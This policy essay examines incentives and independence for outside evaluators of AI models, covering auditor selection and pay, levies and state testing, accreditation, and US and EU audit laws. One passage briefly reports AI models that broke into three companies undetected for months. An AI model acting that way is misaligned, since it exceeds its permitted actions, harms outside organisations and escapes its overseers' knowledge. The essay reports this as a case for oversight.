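The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year later. When it started, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomise accuracy pay separately.

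There are good reasons to think each change depended on the others to work. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have benefited from a reputation for leniency even with repeat checks. And an assigned auditor who was paid too little could not have afforded to take the samples.

### What carries over to AI?

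AI evaluators seldom have anything as definite to check as in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom, which promotes independent verification, Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI says no hard standards define sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she always has to help clients define what a good result would be.

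Paying evaluators for accuracy is therefore the hardest part to copy. If a fund rewarded AI evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator, an evaluator who found a new kind of danger might lose money because the second had missed it.

Repeat checks are more promising for narrow questions, provided the samples are large enough. Suppose one evaluator reports that Heron answered 2 of 100 dangerous requests, and a second evaluator using the same method finds 6 of 100. The difference could easily be chance. If the figures were 20 and 60 out of 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and someone should ask the first evaluator what happened.

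AI evaluators also write fewer reports, so each one needs a higher chance of a repeat check. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each had a 20% chance of a check, the chance of at least one check would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

If an AI evaluator falsified three reports a year, the chance of checking at least one of them would be only 49%. Raising that chance to 96% would require checking about two-thirds of the evaluator's reports.

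Assigning evaluators at random is harder when only a few organisations can do the work. It can also waste what evaluators learn about a developer, which can take time to build up. METR, for example, needed three visits to OpenAI to gather adequate evidence on the Hugging Face attack. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit settings where auditors need time to get to know a client.

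The biggest difference is that the dirtiest plants in Gujarat had reason to fear closure after a bad report, while most AI evaluators report to nobody who can impose a comparable penalty. So better incentives for evaluators could make reports more truthful without making models much safer.

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that certification and rotation can fail when the organisation being examined chooses and pays its examiner. Its 29% rate of false reports can't be assumed to apply to AI evaluations, because AI evaluators often publish their work under their own names, whereas the Gujarat auditors sent theirs to a regulator that barely read them.

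### The warning from credit ratings

The table compares five ways to pay for AI evaluations.

| Who pays | What the evaluator has reason to do | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Please the developer so that it hires the evaluator again | Credit ratings paid for by the banks selling the securities | Developers shop for a lenient evaluator |
| Donors | Study what donors care about | METR | Donors lose interest or leave some risks unfunded |
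| Developers, through a voluntary pool | Satisfy the managers of the pool | The AI Assessment Fund, proposed in 2025 | A developer stops contributing |
| Developers, through a compulsory levy | Satisfy the public body that assigns the work | The fund designed by Kalkar and colleagues in 2026 | Industry or politicians gain control of the body |
| Taxpayers, through a state tester | Follow the government's priorities | AISI and CAISI | The government steers or restricts the tests |

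Direct payment by the company being evaluated has the worst record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were. Kalkar and colleagues recount how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the securities when the housing market fell. This happened even though the agencies had official government designation.

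Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help explain the failure. One found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The prospect of being rehired can tempt an evaluator to be lenient, even if no one offers a bribe. Suppose that after each report, Alder rehires a lenient evaluator 90% of the time and a strict one 50% of the time (these numbers are invented). The lenient evaluator can expect to write 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 reports for Alder before losing the work, and the strict one 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

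A well-known evaluator's fear of losing its reputation may not be enough to keep its reports reliable. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors guard their reputations better in a market with few firms, and AI evaluation is such a market now. But they add that without regulatory oversight, the quality of reporting has not been reliably high even in very concentrated US markets.

Many AI evaluators take no fee from developers, so the comparison with rating agencies is less direct, but they still depend on developers for access. Changing who pays therefore solves only part of the problem if the developer still chooses the evaluator.

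### Donations and voluntary pools

METR has received $71 million in recent commitments. Its supporters include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, pooled charitable funds, and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

Before METR raised that money, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had called philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain a whole system of evaluators in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. METR's success partly answers this concern, but one famous organisation's fundraising is weak evidence that a new evaluator could raise money to study, say, errors in benefit decisions. Donors can free an evaluator from developers' money, but they also influence which questions get answered.

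Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers instead pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that this contribution would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company, and they compare it with what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

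Koivula and Tlaie's model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This is an encouraging precedent for voluntary action, but brewers had their own breweries to protect, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people with no connection to its developer. Developers therefore have a weaker reason to pay for strict inspections. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this and want liability laws and cheaper insurance for companies that accept credible assessments.

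The formula would be fairer if it also counted spending on rented computing. A developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending of its own, and would otherwise pay less than a rival that builds data centres.

A voluntary pool still depends on its contributors' money, even if they can't interfere with individual decisions. For example, Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. An AI developer could likewise leave an evaluator's report alone, then stop paying into the pool a year later.

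### A compulsory levy

Kalkar and colleagues would require developers by law to pay for evaluations, with higher fees for larger or more complex ones. A fund administrator would collect the fees, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

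1. Evaluations themselves.
2. A protected reserve for repeat tests, retesting and incident investigations, which neither the companies that pay nor the original evaluators could veto.
3. Grants for better methods, training and new evaluators.
4. Public reports on combined findings.
5. Administration and oversight.

Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan. A committee would exclude bids that were technically weak or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. It could also rotate work among qualified evaluators. Alder could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement.

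This differs from the Gujarat system, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random and fixed the fee. Competitive bids make sense because AI evaluations vary so much, but they could again lead auditors to cut corners to offer a low price. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by letting reviews of an evaluator's past work affect its chances of future assignments. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, and would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

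The proposed AI fund is modelled on existing levies, but most of those support something narrower. American public companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the state itself decides whether to approve them. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. The Gujarat trial is the closest test of the fund's main idea.

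The design's weak point is that the administrator would operate under the same body that decides which evaluators qualify. Kalkar and colleagues want the two governed separately, but a government that gained influence over the parent body could still affect who gets a licence and who gets work. Placing the fund in a different institution would be slower and more expensive, but safer.

Of the five models, a compulsory levy does the most to separate the developer from choosing and paying the evaluator, but it needs legislation. In the meantime, a developer could fund an evaluation through an independent nonprofit and let that nonprofit choose the evaluator. OpenAI or Anthropic could try this with a single AI model.

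### Should the state do the testing?

A government could avoid the market for evaluators by testing models itself. The Gujarat researchers also studied more frequent state inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer account of the project, reports that they hired the regulator's recently retired staff and roughly doubled inspections, from two a year per plant to four. The regulator cited the plants for more violations, but the plants' pollution did not fall significantly.

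These results were preliminary, and the best estimate was still a small fall of about 0.1 standard deviations. This estimate is too uncertain to show that private audits work better than state inspections. The researchers think extra inspections had little effect because several more steps had to follow before any penalty. The problem is more serious for AISI, which can find a danger in a model but has no power to stop its release.

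In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes in other industries and proposed a three-step method for dividing the work between public and private bodies. It considers how much harm the technology could do, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private evaluators under public oversight could handle tests that query a model, along with audits of company practice and security.

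On this view, a government institute should help test whether Heron can assist in making a virus with its safeguards off, because the questions and the answers may be dangerous. A private auditor could check whether staff at Alder followed its safety policy. The arrangement would be expensive for the state. Stein and colleagues think the US and the EU might each need hundreds of staff.

The main objection to a government tester is that politicians can steer it. In September 2026, AISI reportedly lost early access to several models because of a White House request that had little to do with the models' safety. A government might also play down dangers in a national champion's product or exaggerate them in a foreign one. Officials can do this without altering any findings, by choosing which models to test and which reports to publish.

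Private evaluators are still partly exposed to political influence if they need a government licence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a nongovernmental body could award the licence instead, which would also avoid the limits that government salary caps place on hiring. They cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees in the US, as an example.

State and private evaluators could also repeat some of each other's tests. A minister who wanted to hide a result would then have to influence both evaluators, and a developer that had won over a private evaluator would still be tested by the state. This wouldn't work for secret tests, where readers would have to trust the government. For those, an allied country's institute could provide a second opinion, if the developer's home government allowed it.

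### Who checks the evaluators?

Brown told Fathom that accreditation is the first thing he would build, because clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. Kalkar and colleagues would accredit an evaluator only for particular kinds of work, so a specialist in AI tutors would need separate accreditation to test hacking skills. The accrediting body would not run evaluations itself.

Accreditation can exclude incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't remove a competent evaluator's reason to be lenient, so someone also has to inspect the work. The Gujarat auditors and the credit rating agencies all had official approval.

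Rotation has a similar limit. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to move on after a set period so that they don't become dependent on one developer. But in Gujarat, a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one. Rotation should work better if the developer doesn't choose the successor, though the new evaluator will still have to learn how the company works.

Evaluators could also take proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some of these tests among an evaluator's normal cases, so that the evaluator can't make a special effort on them. Duflo and colleagues mention a related idea from economic theory: whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

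This method suits AI better than pollution, because a developer can deliberately plant a flaw in a copy of a model. If an evaluator finds 16 of 20 planted flaws (an invented result), readers can estimate that it misses about 20% of flaws of that kind, instead of guessing how strict it is. Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the evaluator may miss more of them.

Kalkar and colleagues model their repeat checks on the PCAOB. The oversight body would review a random selection of evaluations, and those that had serious consequences or prompted credible complaints. It could accept an evaluation, ask for corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator would have to pay for any new analysis needed to support its conclusions, and would get no new work after repeated failures. The Gujarat researchers warn that checkers might eventually collude with auditors, so the reviewers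 should also change from time to time.

Experience in accounting suggests that AI evaluators should also be barred from selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. An evaluator could still describe a flaw in enough detail for the developer to fix it. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and Koivula and Tlaie recount how it ignored signs of fraud. American law now bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

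### Access disputes and legal risk

A developer could still refuse to hand over records to an evaluator chosen and paid by an independent fund. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority whose decisions would be final and legally binding. As with data requests under the EU's Digital Services Act, a developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, which the authority could accept or reject. A separate panel of evaluators would review technical disputes over the findings.

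As far as Apollo's published terms show, it had no such arbiter in its dispute with OpenAI over scope. An arbiter would also need short deadlines, because otherwise a developer could release its model before the dispute was settled.

Legal authority over one organisation may not be enough if another holds the data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency failed to give state auditors complete and timely data about its automated system because it relied on an outside developer for the data. An arbiter dealing with a hospital that uses Heron might therefore need authority over Alder as well as the hospital.

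The law is also unclear about who is liable if a model passes an evaluation and then causes harm. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators and gives insurers little basis for covering them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator earns $1 million for a report and faces a 2% chance of a $500 million claim. Its expected loss is $10 million, so taking the job would make no financial sense. If the law capped its liability at $20 million, the expected loss would be $400,000, which it could insure against and include in its fee.

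Full immunity would make it even easier for new evaluators to enter the field, but would weaken their incentive to be careful. Kalkar and colleagues note that a federal draft bill of June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An evaluator that carelessly skipped half its tests might owe nothing to the people harmed. A better rule would protect evaluators who followed a published plan and disclosed its limits, and leave careless ones liable up to a cap.

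## Which laws require outside evaluation, and what do they leave to the developer?

Most of these safeguards would need legislation. As of December 2026, no state or federal law in the US yet requires developers of advanced AI models to undergo outside evaluation. Illinois will be the first state to require it, from 2028, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed transparency duties on large developers, but not a yearly independent audit. The EU already expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, though mainly through a voluntary code.

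The table compares the laws that legislatures have passed. The EU has two columns because its AI Act applies to every developer that offers models there, while its Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Connecticut HB 5222 | EU Code of Practice | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in December 2026 | Audits start in 2028 | Rules for evaluators due by 2028, auditor registry by 2029 | Pilot | In effect | In effect |
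| Who must take part? | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, with two exceptions | Any developer whose "systemic risk" model the Commission decides to evaluate |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The state approves up to five | The developer | The Commission |
| What access does the developer owe? | All materials "reasonably necessary" | None | None unless it joins | Adequate access, information and time | Access through an interface or other means, including source code |
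| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | No audit results, unless the developer chooses | Findings on the pilot as a whole | A summary, where needed to deal with the risk | No required report |
| What does refusal cost? | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No penalty | The loss of some support in civil lawsuits | The company must prove compliance another way | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

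### What will an Illinois auditor check?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

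But the auditor doesn't have to test any model, and each company sets its own danger thresholds. Suppose Alder's framework treats Heron as dangerous only if it can design a virus without human help. Alder could then release Heron under the framework even if it gives a novice substantial help, and the auditor could correctly report that Alder complied. The Act also fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change within 30 days and justify it, so readers would at least see that the company had weakened a promise.

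Outside testing of models remains optional. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, each time it releases a model, summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that skipped outside testing would therefore have to disclose it, whereas with Mythos 5.1 people learned of the gap from a newspaper story.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors, and it sets penalties for developers but none for auditors.

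Auditors can see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, along with other materials that are "reasonably necessary". Alder may make them work on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down. These are sensible protections for secrets, but the Act names no one to decide which materials are necessary. It also doesn't mention staff interviews or use of the model, so Alder could argue that neither counts as "materials".

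Alder then has 30 days to publish the report. It may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies each one. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, so officials may have to judge the redactions from Alder's description of them.

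The fines are small for companies of this size. If Alder has revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. If an audit costs Alder $2 million (an invented figure), skipping it once would be cheaper, even with the maximum fine. Skipping it again could cost up to $3 million, so the fine alone would then be a reason to comply.

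### Rules for evaluators in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage an IVO, and an IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

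CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the law in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

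AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI must first join a public registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't evaluate systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same company in the previous 12 months. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

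Lawmakers weakened one of these rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only while they are taking part in it. An auditor can therefore hope to be hired by the company soon after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead.

AB 1405 improves on Illinois in one respect, by requiring the auditor to report any material gap in the evidence or access it received. But this report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. Illinois requires publication, but the auditor only has to describe what it reviewed, not what it was refused. Readers would learn much more from a law that combined the two rules.

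Connecticut is running a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a research institute will evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to Kalkar and colleagues, these organisations assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state, and companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would license them on a voluntary basis.

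### The EU Code's rule and its exceptions

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such risk. The Act's articles don't require an outside evaluator. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, adds that requirement in its chapter on safety and security.

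Companies that sign this chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. The companies choose the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate security. They must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and explain their choice in a report to the EU's AI Office.

One of the two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The company makes this comparison itself, using benchmark scores and what it knows about the model's design. This means evaluators don't have to retest every minor update, but an error in the company's tests could exempt a model that needed an outside check.

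The other exception applies if a company looks early enough for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company may then proceed, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are so few that an honest search could fail, but a company could also set terms that no careful evaluator would accept, then report that nobody was available. The AI Office can ask for the terms, since the company has to justify its use of either exception.

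Signatories to the Code also agree to give a suitable number of evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly. This resembles the safe harbour researchers had asked for, although each company still decides which applicants to admit.

### Who declined to sign?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about outside evaluation, which the Code asks for and the Act's articles leave open. But an evaluation by the company alone would have the weaknesses of any developer-run test, and Meta could have signed while objecting to particular measures.

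Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the rule on outside evaluators. It objected most strongly to the copyright rules. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission couldn't fine a company that failed to do so. It can now enforce demands for documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

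These powers apply to signatories too, but they matter most to companies that haven't signed the Code, like Meta. The Commission has said that these companies may receive more requests for information and access, because it knows less about how they comply. They may also be at a disadvantage if they are fined, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

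Only the Commission's power to appoint experts, among the arrangements in the table, lets someone other than the developer choose who examines a particular model. It is meant for cases where the developer's documents aren't enough or there are signs of a serious risk, so most models will probably never be examined this way.

### The two federal proposals

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs that the Department of Commerce licenses. The other proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would also provide for assessments twice a year, by IVOs that CAISI licenses, and would override some state AI laws.

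Neither was law when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field in October. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. For now, the closest thing to a national rule is the White House Accord, which is voluntary. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, nonetheless told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

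A federal law could replace the Illinois audit without overriding it, because the Illinois Act lets companies follow a designated federal standard instead if that standard requires independent audits that are at least as strict. If a federal law overrode the state's audit and put nothing comparable in its place, developers would face less scrutiny in 2028 than they now expect.

### Does compulsion make an evaluation legitimate?

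In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that outside evaluation should be mandatory. They argue that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and they point out that aircraft makers and drug companies don't have the final say on whether their own products are safe.

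They overstate the point about the OpenAI incident, since Hugging Face had also noticed the intrusion and could have reported it. The point is stronger for Anthropic, which learned that its models had broken into three companies only when it checked its records months later. But a yearly check of company policy might well have missed those break-ins. Fathom also has a stake in the outcome, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the California bill.

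Requiring audits by law solves the problem of silent refusal. If every large developer must publish an audit, neither cost nor the lack of an invitation can explain a missing one. A statute also gives evaluators a mandate from elected lawmakers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But people who support independent auditing may not trust an auditor that Alder picks.

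The choice of auditor still matters a great deal when audits are mandatory. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 800 of 1,000 models are safe. Strict auditors pass 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, while lenient auditors pass 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. The law now requires an audit of every model, and half the auditors are lenient. Developers with safe models choose an auditor at random, but those with unsafe models all choose a lenient one.

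| How developers get an auditor | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Chance that a passed model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose freely | 776 | 160 | 83% |
| A public body assigns one at random | 776 | 100 | 89% |
| Every auditor is strict | 760 | 40 | 95% |

Before any audit, a reader would put the chance that a model is safe at 80%. If developers choose freely, a compulsory audit raises that estimate by only three percentage points.

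The result changes if readers know which auditors are lenient. Lenient auditors pass 396 safe models and 160 unsafe ones, so a model they pass has a 71% chance of being safe, lower than before the audit. Choosing a lenient auditor would then count against the developer. The Illinois Act could help readers learn who is lenient, because each report must list the people involved and describe their methods. But learning this would take a long time, because there are only a handful of large developers to audit each year.

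Gujarat is a warning against relying on compulsion alone, since the law there already required the audits that proved so unreliable.

Developers can also influence the criteria. In Illinois, they write the frameworks that auditors judge them against. In California, the working groups that advise on standards for IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems well. Rival companies have some reason to resist rules that favour one of them, but they may still agree on rules that are easy for them all. The groups must also include AI safety experts, but the law doesn't reserve places for workers or consumers, and the agency only has to consult them "as appropriate".

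Laws can also arrive too late. The lead sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws said in September 2026 that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked developers to agree immediately on a way to pace their work that third parties could verify, though they didn't regard this as a replacement for legislation.

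### Are lawmakers looking for the wrong harms?

Kalkar and colleagues also criticize the new laws for focusing on catastrophic risk. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Illinois Act uses almost the same threshold. An AI hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of disabled applicants would fall far below it.

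The similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic shaped the Illinois law, because California had already used the threshold in its 2025 transparency law. The criticism also fits some laws better than others. SB 813 covers risks from any AI system, and Connecticut's pilot uses standards set by the state. The EU will regulate uses such as hiring under separate rules, but in most cases the company that built the system may assess it itself.

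There is a good argument for making compulsory audits cover catastrophic risks first, since nobody can undo a pandemic and a few companies hold much of the evidence. But organisations that use AI also need evidence from those companies. A hospital can study how Heron affects its patients, but it can't find out how Alder trained the model. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share such information with the IVOs that evaluate deployed systems. Lawmakers could add that duty without weakening the audits for catastrophic risk.

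### Cost, standards and leaks

Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber also warned that a registry of auditors would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence it gets from audited accounts.

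The Chamber is right about the standards. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so a registered auditor might be no better than an unregistered one. Waiting has a drawback too, because auditors and officials will learn which standards work partly by doing audits. California's compromise requires the state to disclaim any endorsement of the auditors it registers, but a company could still advertise its auditor's registration number to customers who have never seen the disclaimer.

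Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois law. An audit at the invented price of $2 million would cost the smallest covered company 0.4% of its revenue, and Alder 0.02%. Because the audit is annual and not tied to a release, it needn't delay a launch. But customers might use a model for most of a year before an auditor looked at how Alder had handled it.

To guard against leaks, Illinois requires auditors to follow the developer's security rules and exempts any full reports or working papers that reach the state from public records requests. With those protections in place, the state could give its officials a right to read the full report at little extra risk. They could then check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a bad result.
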